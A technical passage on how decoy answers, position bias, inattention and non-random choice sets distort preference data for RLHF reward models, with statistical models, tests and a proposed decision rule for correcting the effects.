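Differences in taste between annotators can violate IIA but never regularity, as long as each annotator's own choices obey regularity. Suppose half the annotators like long answers and choose A over B 90% of the time, and the other half like short ones and choose A only 10% of the time. A and B tie overall. Then add A′, a second long answer as good as A. If each group follows Luce's rule, A and A′ each get 28% of all choices and B gets 44%. The overall ratio of A to B changes from 1:1 to about 2:3, although it stays at 9:1 in one group and 1:9 in the other.

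The reason is that the overall share of A in a set $S$ is a weighted average,

$$P(A\mid S)=\sum_k \pi_k\,P_k(A\mid S),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the proportion of annotators of type $k$ and $P_k$ gives their choice probabilities. If adding an answer doesn't raise A's probability for any type, it can't raise the average. The ratio of A's average to B's has no such protection, because the new answer can take most of its votes from one type.

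Vote-splitting therefore reduces A's votes, while a decoy increases them. In the mirrored design, equally good copies should lower the targets' average relative share below 50%, while effective decoys should raise it above 50%. A developer who isn't sure which effect is present can show some annotators {A, B, A′} and others {A, B, D}. With pure vote-splitting, A and A′ together should get about the same share of votes as A got before A′ was added.

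A mediocre copy of A can take votes from A while also drawing votes from B to A. Suppose A and B tie as a pair, and adding the copy changes the shares to 50% for A, 42% for B and 8% for the copy. The copy may have taken eight percentage points from A and moved eight others from B to A, even though it seems to have taken votes only from B. Full rankings can reveal the shift from B to A, as in the earlier 48/40/12 example. If everyone who chose the copy ranks A second, A ranks above B for 58% of people instead of 50%.

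Near-copies don't always split votes evenly. When Rajput and colleagues gave Jev a paraphrase of the wrong label alongside the original, the correct label lost little probability. The paraphrase got only about a third of the two wrong labels' combined probability, though it scored higher than the original wording in a quarter of the texts. The combined share of the similar options is therefore a better sign of vote-splitting than an equal division between them.

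### Position on the screen and the number of answers

Position bias leads annotators to favour an answer because of where it appears on the screen. Suppose a page lists B then A in the pair, and B, A, D in the triple. A has moved from the end to the middle, so an annotator who favours the middle will choose it more often, which looks like a decoy effect from D. If D were replaced with a worse copy of B in the same place, A would keep this gain, whereas a decoy effect would now favour B. If the same three answers were reordered to put a different one in the middle, the position effect would favour that answer instead.

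The effect of an added answer can depend on its position even if position has no effect by itself, so a developer can't rule out position effects just by swapping the answers in a pair. Averaged over all texts, Jev had almost no preference for the first of two labels, but adding the paraphrase of the wrong label shifted the log-odds towards the correct label by 0.57 when the paraphrase came first and by 0.36 when it came last.

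Some choosers react to any third option. Adding unrelated and randomly chosen labels shifted Jev's log-odds by 0.03 to 0.05 towards the correct label. A reviewer who rechecked the data found this shift only for texts where Jev already favoured the correct label, so Rajput and colleagues suggest that an extra option made Jev slightly more decisive. If a judge like this chose from a pair and then a triple, it would seem to show a decoy effect whenever it already favoured the target.

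Longer lists had a much larger effect, and not always in the same direction. With unrelated labels as padding, the typical shift was 0.26 for lists of four and 1.02 for lists of 255, and the longest lists moved the odds against the correct label. A developer who compares queries with different numbers of answers can't assume that a longer list favours the better answer, but the mirrored design avoids this problem.

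### Inattention

Careless annotators can break regularity. Suppose A is unpopular and gets 10% of votes in the pair. The triple takes longer to read, so 30% of annotators give up and click at random. A then gets 7% of all votes from attentive annotators and 10% from random clicks, so its share rises from 10% to 17%. B falls from 90% to 73%, and D gets 10%.

Votes for D are a sign of careless clicking. If careless annotators click each answer equally often, extra guessing in the triple can't raise any answer's share by more than D's share. In the swayed group, A gained eight points while D got 2% of the votes, so random clicking can account for at most two of those points. The mirrored design gives a second check, because guessing raises the less popular answer's share whichever answer the decoy resembles.

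Inattention can also look like repulsion. In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) asked students to pick the largest of three rectangles. When the target and the competitor differed in area by a factor of four, 98.6% of 2,496 choices were correct. In 31 of the 35 errors, the target was the largest but the student chose the decoy. The target therefore lost share overall, and the loss was statistically significant. The researchers attribute these errors to inattention, since the target was plainly larger than the decoy. Annotators who skim two nearly identical answers could make the same mistake, and each such error would reduce the target's share.

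Removing careless participants can change the results. Farmer and colleagues excluded people who chose decoys unusually often, between 2 of 41 and 10 of 52 participants in each experiment. Four of their significant results depended on these exclusions.

Tiredness can have a similar effect even when annotators click carefully. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* starts from the idea that an option's value depends on the chooser's state as well as on the option. An annotator who has judged triples for an hour has read 50% more answers than one who has judged the same number of pairs, and may have come to prefer short answers. Mixing pairs and triples in each session keeps the two conditions comparable.

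### Who saw which answers

The proof that mixtures obey regularity assumes that the same mix of people sees every set. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) shows that regularity can fail when this assumption is false. In its example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat 25% of the time. The rest are dog people, who choose the dog 75% of the time. Adding a fish changes nobody's preference, but cat people see the fish only 25% of the time, while dog people see it 75% of the time.

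Half of the people who see only a cat and a dog are cat people, compared with a tenth of those who also see a fish.

| Pets shown | Cat people in the group | Share choosing the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 50% | 50% |
| Cat, dog, fish | 10% | 70% |

Adding the fish seems to have made dogs 20 points more popular, which violates regularity. If people had been randomly assigned to see the fish, the dog would have received 62.5% of choices in both sets. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that non-random assignment can produce any pattern of choice probabilities, even if each person obeys IIA. Without information about the choosers, no analysis can distinguish the result of such assignment from a real context effect.

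There are signs of the problem in two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops, which researchers often use to test models of context effects. The choices in the surveys violate regularity, and a model with context effects fitted them much better than one without. But the options listed for each person depended on that person's circumstances. For example, walking was an option only for trips under four miles, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household. Once the models accounted for facts about each traveller, adding context effects did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.08 for work and 0.36 for shopping).

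The result for Expedia hotel bookings was less clear. Context effects remained significant after the same kind of adjustment, but the data included little about guests' tastes beyond details such as party size.

*Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) gives an example from a survey about cars. The survey offered more trucks to people who had already said they wanted one, so people seemed to like trucks more when the set contained more trucks. The researchers noticed this only because the effect was suspiciously strong and they went back to the original description of the data. An influential earlier paper that used the survey didn't mention how the survey had chosen the sets.

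The same could happen in chatbot data. Suppose an app shows users two answers and generates a third when they ask for more detail. The users who see three answers will tend to like detail, so the long answer will do better in triples than in pairs even if the third answer influences nobody. Random assignment prevents this, but skipped queries can bring the bias back. If annotators who dislike long texts skip triples more often than pairs, the annotators who still answer triples will favour A. Both groups in the mirrored design see triples of similar length, so skipping should distort that comparison less.

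For existing data, Tomlinson and colleagues propose weighting each choice by the inverse of the probability that someone of the chooser's kind would see the set they saw. In the pet example, a cat person who saw the fish counts four times and a dog person who saw it counts one and a third times. The dog's share is then 62.5% with and without the fish. The method requires records of whatever determined which set each person saw, and every kind of person must have had some chance of seeing each set. Tomlinson and colleagues also propose including the chooser's characteristics in the choice model, which works only if those characteristics capture people's preferences. Developers who log only anonymous votes can't use either method.

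### When the third answer is evidence

A shift towards the target might also be good judgment. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that someone unsure how good the options are can learn something about the target from a decoy.

Suppose an annotator has no idea how A, B and D compare, so all six possible orders are equally likely. A has a one-in-two chance of being better than B. The annotator then notices that A is better than D. This leaves three orders:

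- A, B, D
- A, D, B
- B, A, D

If an annotator notices only that A is better than the decoy D, three orders from best to worst remain possible: A-B-D, A-D-B and B-A-D. A is above B in two of them, so if the orders are equally likely, its chance of being better rises from one half to two thirds. If the annotator also notices that B is better than D, A-D-B drops out and the chance returns to one half. By this argument, an effect should appear only when the decoy is clearly worse than one answer and not the other, which fits Rath and colleagues' experiments with stars and rectangles.

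The full model applies the idea to gambles such as an 83% chance of $12, a 67% chance of $15 and, as the decoy, a 78% chance of $10. The chooser estimates each gamble's value with some error and separately notes which probabilities and payoffs are larger. It then picks the gamble with the highest expected value given both kinds of information. The decoy has no influence if the estimates are free of error. When they contain error, simulated choosers that also use the comparisons earn more than those that rely on the estimates alone, and using the comparisons makes them show a decoy effect.

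Several findings fit this account. With three parameters adjusted, the model matched Wedell's results for gambles with an average error of 1.2 percentage points. It produced a decoy effect at the three decoy positions where people showed one, and no effect at a fourth, symmetric position that favoured neither gamble. The model also produces a similarity effect, because a near-copy of equal value takes choices from the original. When people have less time, they make more mistakes comparing attributes, so the decoy effect should shrink, as it did in an experiment by Pettibone.

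The account also predicts that a decoy will matter less when one option is much better, since even a rough estimate reveals a large difference. Farmer and colleagues found this with gambles. In their first experiment, the decoy effect was significant when the target and competitor were equal in expected value or differed by three points, but not when they differed by six or nine.

In the same experiment, some people switched to a gamble worth three points less when a decoy favoured it, which is a difficulty for the theory. Farmer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the model, reply that a rule can work well over the whole range of choices people face and still leave them worse off in particular cases. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a losing choice in an experiment no longer counts against it. The model's good match with Wedell's data also comes partly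 from tuning. When Howes and colleagues adjusted the model only to the choices that went against the decoy, it predicted larger decoy effects than people showed.

Experiments with unavailable options give conflicting results. By the same reasoning, showing people an option that is better than A but unavailable should lower A's chance of beating B to one third. People chose A less often in one experiment with gambles, but Pettibone and Wedell found that with consumer goods, such options usually helped A or made no clear difference. When they grouped 262 participants by the size of the effect, only 27 consistently moved in the direction the model predicts.

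Other models of inference reach similar conclusions. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) describes a model by Natenzon in which the chooser treats all the options' values as independent draws from the same distribution, so a dominated option is evidence for the option that beats it. In the model in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people make random errors when choosing between two options that are hard to compare, but they still pick the better one more often, and context effects appear only in larger sets. If that model is right, pairwise votes are a safer guide to which answer is better than choices from larger sets, even when many of the votes are mistaken.

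For reward modelling, the most important objection is that the two-thirds argument depends on how the third answer, D, was produced. The argument assumes that D could have turned out better than A. If a developer made D by damaging A, then A was always going to beat D, and its win is no evidence about whether A is better than B. Annotators who don't know how D was made may still treat the win as evidence, and a reward model fitted to their votes would learn that error. If the three answers are independent samples from a chatbot, the inference is more reasonable, and comparing all three may give the developer more information about quality than comparing only A and B.

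*Learning What to Want* proposes showing people the original pair again after the triple, to test whether they learn something lasting from the third option. If D taught them that A is good, they should still prefer A, but if the shift depends on D being there, they should return to their earlier choice. The paper predicts that they will return to it, because experimenters and shops can produce context effects repeatedly. That result would be fairly strong evidence against lasting information. A lasting preference for A would be harder to interpret, since people may just be repeating their last answer. A comparison with annotators who saw an unrelated third answer would help. The test doesn't work for an AI judge that handles each query separately, because it can't remember the triple.

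A developer could also tell half the annotators that D is an edited version of A. If the shift occurs because annotators treat D as evidence about A, it should disappear in that group. However, the message might also draw attention to D's fault and strengthen the effect.

### Scoring by rank

A scoring rule can produce a decoy effect without anyone drawing an inference or changing their mind. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes a model in which people rank the options on each attribute and combine the ranks. In this model, adding a dominated option can reverse a preference even though people attend to the same attributes before and after.

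Suppose a rubric gives an answer 0.4 points for each rival it beats on detail and 0.6 points for each rival it beats on brevity. When only A and B are compared, A is more detailed and B is briefer, so B wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now add D, which has more detail than B but less than A, and is slightly longer than A. A beats both rivals on detail and one on brevity, for 1.4 points. B beats both on brevity and neither on detail, for 1.2. A now wins, although no judgment of A or B has changed. An AI judge that follows such a rubric would fail the consistency check for this reason alone. Asking the judge to score each answer separately on each criterion, then adding up the scores, would show whether the rubric's counting rule is responsible.

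| Possible cause | Pattern in the choices | Query that separates it from a decoy effect |
|---|---|---|
| Similar answers split the vote | The answer that the third one resembles loses votes; regularity holds | Replace the decoy with an equally good copy, or ask for full rankings |
| Position bias | Gains follow a place on the screen | Show the same answers in other orders |
| Reaction to any third answer | The same answer gains whichever one the decoy resembles | Swap the decoys, or use an unrelated third answer |
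| Random clicking | An unpopular answer gains, but by no more than the decoy's share | Swap the decoys and add attention checks |
| Confusing near-copies | The target loses votes to its copy | Make the fault easier to see |
| Different people see different sets | Any pattern, including a violation of regularity | Assign the sets at random |
| The third answer is evidence | The same as a decoy effect | Show the pair again, or explain how the third answer was made |
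| Scoring by rank | The same as a decoy effect | Score each answer separately |

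## What should a detected effect change in fitting the reward model?

In the swayed group, 58% of choices among all three Fahrenheit answers go to the good long answer (A), 40% to the short one (B) and 2% to the padded one (D). A model without context effects fits these shares by giving A a lead over B of ln(58/40), or 0.37 in log-odds. It therefore predicts that A would beat B 59% of the time in a pair, but the two tie when annotators see only those answers. A developer who calls the 0.37 lead an error is assuming that the reward should match the pairwise choices. Someone who trusts the three-way choices more would call the tie an error, and no statistical method can settle which of them is right.

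### Which choice set should the reward represent?

A user usually sees one answer at a time, so neither query matches what the user sees. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues suggest treating RLHF judgments as survey measurements rather than observations of stable preferences. On that view, choosing the reference is like choosing the wording of a survey question. A developer has at least four options.

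Pairs are the easiest to use, because most preference data already come from them and they suit the Bradley–Terry model. But the other answer in a pair is also context, so D's worked example may look more valuable next to B, which has none, than it would to a user who sees D alone.

Averaging over many choice sets makes sense if any one set is arbitrary, or if the chatbot itself shows users several drafts. The result depends on which sets are included. In the example, the pair and the triple with D average to a lead of 0.19 for A. Adding a mirrored triple, in which a flawed copy of B helps B as much as D helps A, brings the average back to zero.

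Ratings of single answers best match what the user sees. In Tripathi and colleagues' experiment, AI judges were harder to sway with style when they scored answers separately. However, people use rating scales differently, many good answers will get the same rating, and annotators may compare each answer with the one they rated before it.

A considered judgment is what annotators would conclude with enough time, the relevant facts and knowledge of how each answer came about. It is the best target if the reward should represent what is good for the user rather than a first impression. It is also the most expensive option, and asking annotators for reasons does not guarantee a considered judgment. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then justify some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one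 they had chosen. They did not object in 91% of these cases, and some wrote detailed reasons for preferring the rejected answer.

For most projects, the pair seems a sensible reference, which the developer can check against careful judgments of a few hundred pairs. If the pair is the reference, A's lead of 0.37 is an error that the developer should keep out of the scores.

### Keeping the effect out of the data

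If annotators compared only two answers at a time, a decoy effect in triples has not affected the training data, so the fit needs no correction and the decoy queries can remain an audit. The problem arises when the people or AI judges who produced the training data saw three or more answers at once, for example to rank them.

Queries with designed decoys overstate the problem if few ordinary queries contain a decoy. Suppose one ordinary query in ten includes a worse copy of the long answer, and none includes a worse copy of the short one. The average false lead for long answers is then roughly 0.037 instead of 0.37, which turns an even split into 50.9% in favor of long answers. If worse copies of short answers are just as common, the errors should roughly cancel across prompts, although they remain on individual prompts. Checking a few hundred ordinary queries by hand could provide estimates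 of both rates.

Returning to pairs prevents the effect but requires more reading. Ranking three answers gives three comparisons after reading three answers, while three separate pairs involve reading six. A compromise that requires less reading is to keep the larger sets but use software to find near-copies in the same query and replace one of them. This also prevents similar answers from dividing annotators' choices between them. The reward model still needs to learn the difference between a good answer and a slightly worse version of it, so the developer can put those two in a separate pair.

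### Context terms for individual answers

A developer who already has choices from sets of different sizes can model the effect instead. In the simplest version, the log-odds of A against B are

$$L=(s_A-s_B)+c\,d,$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores, $d$ is 1 if the decoy appears and 0 if it doesn't, and $c$ is its effect. The pair gives $s_A-s_B=0$, and the triple then gives $c=0.37$. The context term absorbs the whole shift and the scores stay tied.

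Triples alone show only that the true lead and the decoy effect add up to 0.37. A true lead of 0.37 with no decoy effect fits them perfectly, and so does a tie with an effect of 0.37, or a lead of 1 with an effect of −0.63. More triples of the same kind would estimate the sum more precisely but would not separate the lead from the effect.

Mirrored triples can replace the pair if both decoys are equally strong. The leads are then 0.37 and −0.37, and their average correctly gives a tie. If only the decoy that copies A has an effect, the leads are 0.37 and 0, so a fit that assumes equal strength gives A a lead of 0.19 and predicts that A wins 55% of pairs.

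Seshadri and colleagues extend the idea to any number of options. Each option $x$ has a base score $v_x$, and every other option $z$ in the choice set $C$ changes its utility by $v_{x\mid z}$:

$$P(x\mid C)=\frac{\exp\left(v_x+\sum_{z\in C\setminus x}v_{x\mid z}\right)}{\sum_{y\in C}\exp\left(v_y+\sum_{z\in C\setminus y}v_{y\mid z}\right)}.$$

The base scores add up to zero, and so do the effects of each option on all the others. Writing $u_{xz}=v_{x\mid z}-v_z$ turns this into an equivalent formula without separate base scores:

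$$P(x\mid C)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_{z\in C\setminus x}u_{xz}\right)}{\sum_{y\in C}\exp\left(\sum_{z\in C\setminus y}u_{yz}\right)}.$$

With three options, the model has five free numbers, as many as there are free choice probabilities, so it fits the swayed group's three pairs and one triple exactly. These are the values:

| Answer | Base score | Effect of A on it | Effect of B on it | Effect of D on it |
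|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.32 | – | −0.26 | +0.19 |
| B | 0.26 | +0.80 | – | −0.19 |
| D | −1.58 | −0.80 | +0.26 | – |

In the pair, A and B each have a utility of 1.06, so they tie. Adding D raises A's utility by 0.19 and lowers B's by 0.19, which produces the lead of 0.37.

Training the chatbot on the base scores would make matters much worse in this example, even though they look like preferences with the context removed. A's base score is 1.07 higher than B's, which implies that A would beat B in 74% of pairs. Most of this lead comes from A's larger margin of victory over D. The steady group, which has no decoy effect, would get an even larger base lead of 1.25. The base score depends on the rule that the effects add up to zero and on which other options are in the collection, although Seshadri and colleagues describe it as an option's intrinsic contribution to its utility.

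The developer should therefore use the fitted model to predict choices in the reference context. For pairs, the log-odds of $x$ against $y$ are $u_{xy}-u_{yx}$, which are correctly zero for A and B. The developer must still convert these predictions into one score per answer before training a chatbot on them. An equally weighted Bradley–Terry fit again gives A 57.5% against B, and the three-answer cycle described by Dong and colleagues would be even harder to convert. Even after a context model removes a decoy's influence, people's preferences may not fit on a single scale. Giving more weight to comparisons between good answers at least moves the misfit to pairs like B and D, where it does less harm.

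### What a context model needs from the data

Identifying this model requires choices from sets of more than one size. With four or more options, choices from every pair and every triple are enough. Ten answers to one prompt give 45 pairs and 120 triples, or 16,500 judgments at 100 per set. Giving each option two short lists of numbers instead, one for how it responds to other options and one for how it influences them, leaves fewer values to estimate but still requires more than one set size.

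A fit to data from one set size will still produce parameter estimates if the developer adds regularization, a penalty that favours small parameter values. Seshadri and colleagues did this with 3,355 judgments in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the odd one out. Their model predicted new judgments better than models without context effects. But where several sets of parameters fit equally well, the penalty determined which set the fit returned, so the data don't support reading those parameters as preferences and context effects.

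Such a fit can mislead, as the running example shows. If the developer has only pairs and uses a very small squared penalty, each $u_{xy}$ becomes half the log-odds of $x$ against $y$. From the swayed group's pairs, the model then predicts a triple of 77/22/1, a far larger decoy effect than the real 58/40/2. It makes the same prediction for the steady group, whose real shares are 49.5/49.5/1. Seshadri and colleagues call this kind of fit quite possibly the best one could hope for from pairs alone, but here the decoy effect it predicts comes only from unequal pairwise margins.

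### The likelihood test

A likelihood-ratio test shows whether context terms improve the fit by more than chance would. The developer fits the data with and without them and calculates

$$G=2\left(\ln L_{\text{context}}-\ln L_{\text{plain}}\right),$$

where $L$ is the probability that each fitted model gives to the recorded choices. If IIA holds and the sample is large, $G$ follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of extra parameters, which is $n(n-2)$ for the full model with $n$ options, or 3 for three options and 80 for ten.

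In the earlier example of 400 choices from the pair and 400 from the triple, the single extra parameter is D's effect on the choice between A and B. $G$ is 6.75, above the usual threshold of 3.84, and the p-value is 0.009. This agrees with the simpler comparison of log-odds, as expected.

The number of extra parameters affects how reliable the test is. In simulations by Seshadri and colleagues with six options, their test rejected IIA slightly less than 5% of the time when IIA held. A test that allowed a separate set of probabilities for every choice set rejected it far too often in small and medium samples.

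Rejecting IIA does not establish a decoy effect, because the steady group would also fail the full test. Seshadri and colleagues rejected IIA for the San Francisco travel surveys with a p-value of 10⁻⁷, but later work found no significant context effects in those surveys after accounting for facts about the travellers.

### Context terms for features

Separate terms for individual answers are of little use in a reward model, because each prompt has its own answers and the chatbot will write new ones. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* attaches the context effects to features such as price or length. An option has a list of feature values $x_i$, and $\bar x_C$ is the average of these lists over the choice set:

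$$P(i\mid C)=\frac{\exp\left([\theta+M\bar x_C]^{\top}x_i\right)}{\sum_{j\in C}\exp\left([\theta+M\bar x_C]^{\top}x_j\right)}.$$

The weights $\theta$ give the ordinary importance of each feature. Each entry of the matrix $M$ gives the effect of one feature's average on the importance of that feature or another.

Suppose length is 1 for A and D and 0 for B. Average length is then 1/2 in the pair {A, B} and 2/3 in the triple {A, B, D}. If the weight on length rises by 2.23 per unit of average length, adding D raises that weight by 2.23 × 1/6, or 0.37, which accounts for A's gain. If the weight instead fell as average length rose, the result would be vote-splitting, where adding a long answer hurts the other long answers.

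The formula uses average length, which an equally good copy of A raises just as much as a padded one, so it predicts the same gain for A in both cases. Adding answer quality as a separate feature doesn't solve the problem, because a flawed copy of A and a flawed copy of B lower average quality equally, though the first should help A and the second should help B. The developer would need a feature that combines length and quality, such as their product.

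With $d$ features, the model has $d^2+d$ parameters. That is 20 parameters for four measured features, but nearly 17 million for a reward model that represents each answer with 4,096 numbers. The data must also include at least $d+1$ choice sets whose average features differ in enough ways. A developer could start with a few features that they deliberately vary through the decoys.

Unlike the model of Seshadri and colleagues, this one can sometimes be fitted to pairs alone, but only because it assumes that the ordinary value of a feature is a straight line. With one feature, the log-odds in a pair are

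$$\left(\theta+m\,\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\right)(x_i-x_j)=\left(\theta x_i+\frac{m x_i^2}{2}\right)-\left(\theta x_j+\frac{m x_j^2}{2}\right).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model in which the score is a curve. If people like detail up to a point and then lose patience, that preference could appear as a context effect in a fit to pairs. Varying the third answer while keeping A and B the same separates the two explanations.

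The paper's results also show that a statistically significant context effect may barely improve prediction. Context terms significantly improved the fit in four of seven general data sets, including one of 276,593 hotel bookings. When the fitted models ranked the hotels offered in new searches, the booked hotel was on average 38.6% of the way down the list without context terms and 38.0% with them. For sushi choices, the p-value was about one in six million, but predictions did not improve. The largest gain among the four data sets was for choices between hypothetical cars, where the chosen car's average position moved from 29.4% to 26.6% of the way down the list.

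To score a single answer during chatbot training, the developer has to decide which average features to put in the formula. Using those of a typical pair keeps the scores tied to the chosen reference, but using the features of the other answers the annotator saw would put the decoy effect back into the reward.

### Discounting similar answers

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a correction for vote-splitting. They study how robots can predict people's movements, where the standard model counts nearly identical paths as separate options. Their remedy divides each option's weight by its total similarity to the options available. For a finite set, it amounts to

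$$P(i\mid C)\propto\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j\in C}s(i,j)},$$

where $s(i,j)$ is 1 for options with identical features and falls towards 0 as they become less alike.

In an online experiment about routes around an obstacle, 47.5% of people chose the left path when there was one good path on each side. A second group, of 37 people, saw two more good paths on the right, and 41% of them chose the left path. For this group, the standard model predicted 23%, while the model with discounting predicted 47.5%, which did not differ significantly from the observed 41%.

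The correction works well for vote-splitting among answers. In the earlier example, two similar answers got 30% each and the minority's answer got 40%. If the similar answers count as duplicates, the correction halves their weights, so each must have a fitted value of 60, compared with 40 for the minority's answer. The model then correctly predicts that either one would win 60% of the time when paired against the minority's answer.

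The same correction makes the error worse when applied to a decoy effect. If A and D count as duplicates, the fit treats A's 58% as a share that D has already reduced. A's fitted odds against B become 2 × 58 to 40, a lead of 1.06 instead of 0.37, and the model predicts that A would win 74% of pairs. Bobu and colleagues did not test dominated options, but in their simulations, discounting made inference more accurate when the simulated people followed the discounting model and less accurate when they followed the standard model. A developer should therefore establish whether similar answers lower or raise each other's share of choices before using this correction.

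### Training annotators or changing the question

A developer can try to make people's answers fit the model instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a delivery vehicle earns points on a grid. Participants compared pairs of routes, and the researchers tried to make them judge either by the points earned along the route or by how good the driving decisions were.

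When people judged routes in the same game, training significantly moved their choices towards whichever rule they had learned, with ten people per condition. In a new game, training on points still had a significant effect but training on decisions did not, perhaps because the calculations tired people out. Closer agreement with a rule did not always help the robot, since rewards learned from people trained to count points performed relatively poorly in the original game.

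Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" significantly moved choices towards points, but asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to encourage one rule significantly moved choices towards another.

Nobody in these experiments saw a decoy or a chatbot answer. A developer could adapt the approach by asking, "Which answer would help most if the user saw only that one?" or by training annotators to compare every pair before choosing from a triple. Both ideas need a randomized test, since asking people to rate televisions before choosing brought the decoy effect back in one experiment. The researchers had taught participants the correct reward for the game, so they could check whether the learned reward was better. A developer usually has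 no correct reward for chatbot answers to compare against, so training might make judgments more uniform but no more accurate.

### When the recorded choice set is wrong

All these remedies assume that the developer knows which answers the annotator considered, and rank-breaking can erase that information. The loss is harmless if IIA holds, but if there is a decoy effect, a choice made with D present is recorded as if the annotator had seen only two answers, and no context term can correct the error.

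The opposite mistake is to record an answer that the annotator never read. Suppose three answers are equally good, the third is always at the bottom of the page, and 30% of annotators choose between the first two without scrolling. The first two get 38.3% each and the third gets 23.3%. A Plackett–Luce fit then gives each of the first two a reward 0.50 higher than the third, a larger error than the decoy effect in the running example. If the order is fixed, the reward model learns to underrate whatever usually comes last. Randomizing the order would make the three shares equal.

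Robotics researchers face a harder version of this problem, because nobody can list every movement a person might have made. Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people guiding a robot arm and sampled different sets of alternative movements. With one recording and a small sample, the standard model's conclusions varied more between samples than those of the model with discounting in two of the three tasks. With all 12 recordings combined, the conclusions of the model with discounting varied more. Annotation software can avoid this uncertainty about the alternatives by logging every answer it displays and whether the annotator scrolled to it.

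Errors in the record do the most harm when they consistently favour one kind of answer. If the decoys missing from the record are always copies of long answers, the reward model will learn to favour length across prompts. If the missing decoys are unrelated to length, quality and everything else the model can detect, the errors mostly add noise.

### Damage that accuracy misses

Developers often check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. This measure cannot detect the false lead in the running example. Since A and B tie, a model is right half the time whether it always favours A or always favours B. If the test labels come from the same triples as the training labels, a model with the false lead is right 59% of the time, so the false lead looks like an improvement.

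Wu shows that swapped labels can damage a reward model trained on a full-sized data set while barely changing its accuracy. He took 160,800 comparisons of chatbot answers from a public collection and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some of them before training two kinds of reward model. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but it reversed its preference in 11% of the test pairs. Some reversals introduced errors and others corrected them, so they largely cancelled out in the accuracy figure. Swapping 16% of labels halved the smaller model's average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, and swapping 33% halved the larger model's.

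Errors in close comparisons did the most damage. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest in score, the smaller model reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest differences. Decoys probably also influence close comparisons most. In the running example, the effect moves A's share against B from 50% to 59%, which is like changing about nine labels in a hundred.

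The comparison is limited because Wu's random swaps shrink the differences between scores, while a decoy effect pushes them in a consistent direction. His experiment therefore shows that accuracy is a poor way to detect a corrupted reward model, but it doesn't measure how much harm a decoy would do. He also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels swapped, the model trained on clean labels scored the picks no higher than random ones, yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers increased.

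A false lead can grow during chatbot training. In the standard setup, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving one answer rather than another by

$$e^{\Delta r/\beta},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a lead of 0.37 multiplies the odds by 41. A chatbot that was equally likely to give A or B would then give A 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the calculation shows why a small error in a close comparison can matter more than a large error in an easy one.

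A better check uses fresh pairs of targets and competitors that annotators judged without a decoy. For each pair, the developer subtracts the observed log-odds of choosing the target from the reward model's predicted log-odds, then averages the results. An average clearly above zero means the model has learned an attraction effect, and one clearly below zero means it has learned a repulsion effect.

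### A proposed decision rule

The size of a decoy effect in an audit matters less than the false lead it gives one kind of answer in the training data. A rough estimate of that lead is the effect in log-odds times the share of training queries with a similar decoy, minus the same product for decoys that favour the other kind of answer. Dividing this estimate by $\beta$ shows how far the lead could move the chatbot. If the ratio is below 0.2, an even split between two answers would shift by less than five percentage points. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and an effect of 0.37, the ratio stays below 0.2 if one-sided decoys appear in no more than about 5% of queries.

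These thresholds and the rule below are proposals, with no experiment on chatbot reward models behind them.

| What the audit finds | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| The interval for the shift lies within five points of zero on both sides | Fit as usual, and repeat the audit if the annotators, AI judge or task changes |
| A decoy effect in triples, but the training data contain only pairs | Fit as usual and keep the decoy queries for audits |
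| A decoy effect in the training data, with a false lead below 0.2β | Fit as usual, but keep near-copies out of future queries |
| A decoy effect in the training data, with a false lead above 0.2β | Collect pairs for the affected prompts; add context terms only if there are also enough triples |
| Decoys push choices away from the target | Apply the same thresholds to the size of the false lead, and do not discount similar answers |
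| Equally good copies split the vote and regularity holds | Break full rankings into pairs, or discount similar answers |
| Annotators treat the third answer as evidence about quality | Keep the triples if the answers are independent samples; leave them out if someone made the third by damaging another |

When the cause is unclear, collecting new pairs is safer than adding a context term to the model, because a term fitted to the wrong cause can increase the error. After any change, the developer should refit the reward model and check it on fresh pairs. If the average error does not move towards zero, the extra terms are not justified.
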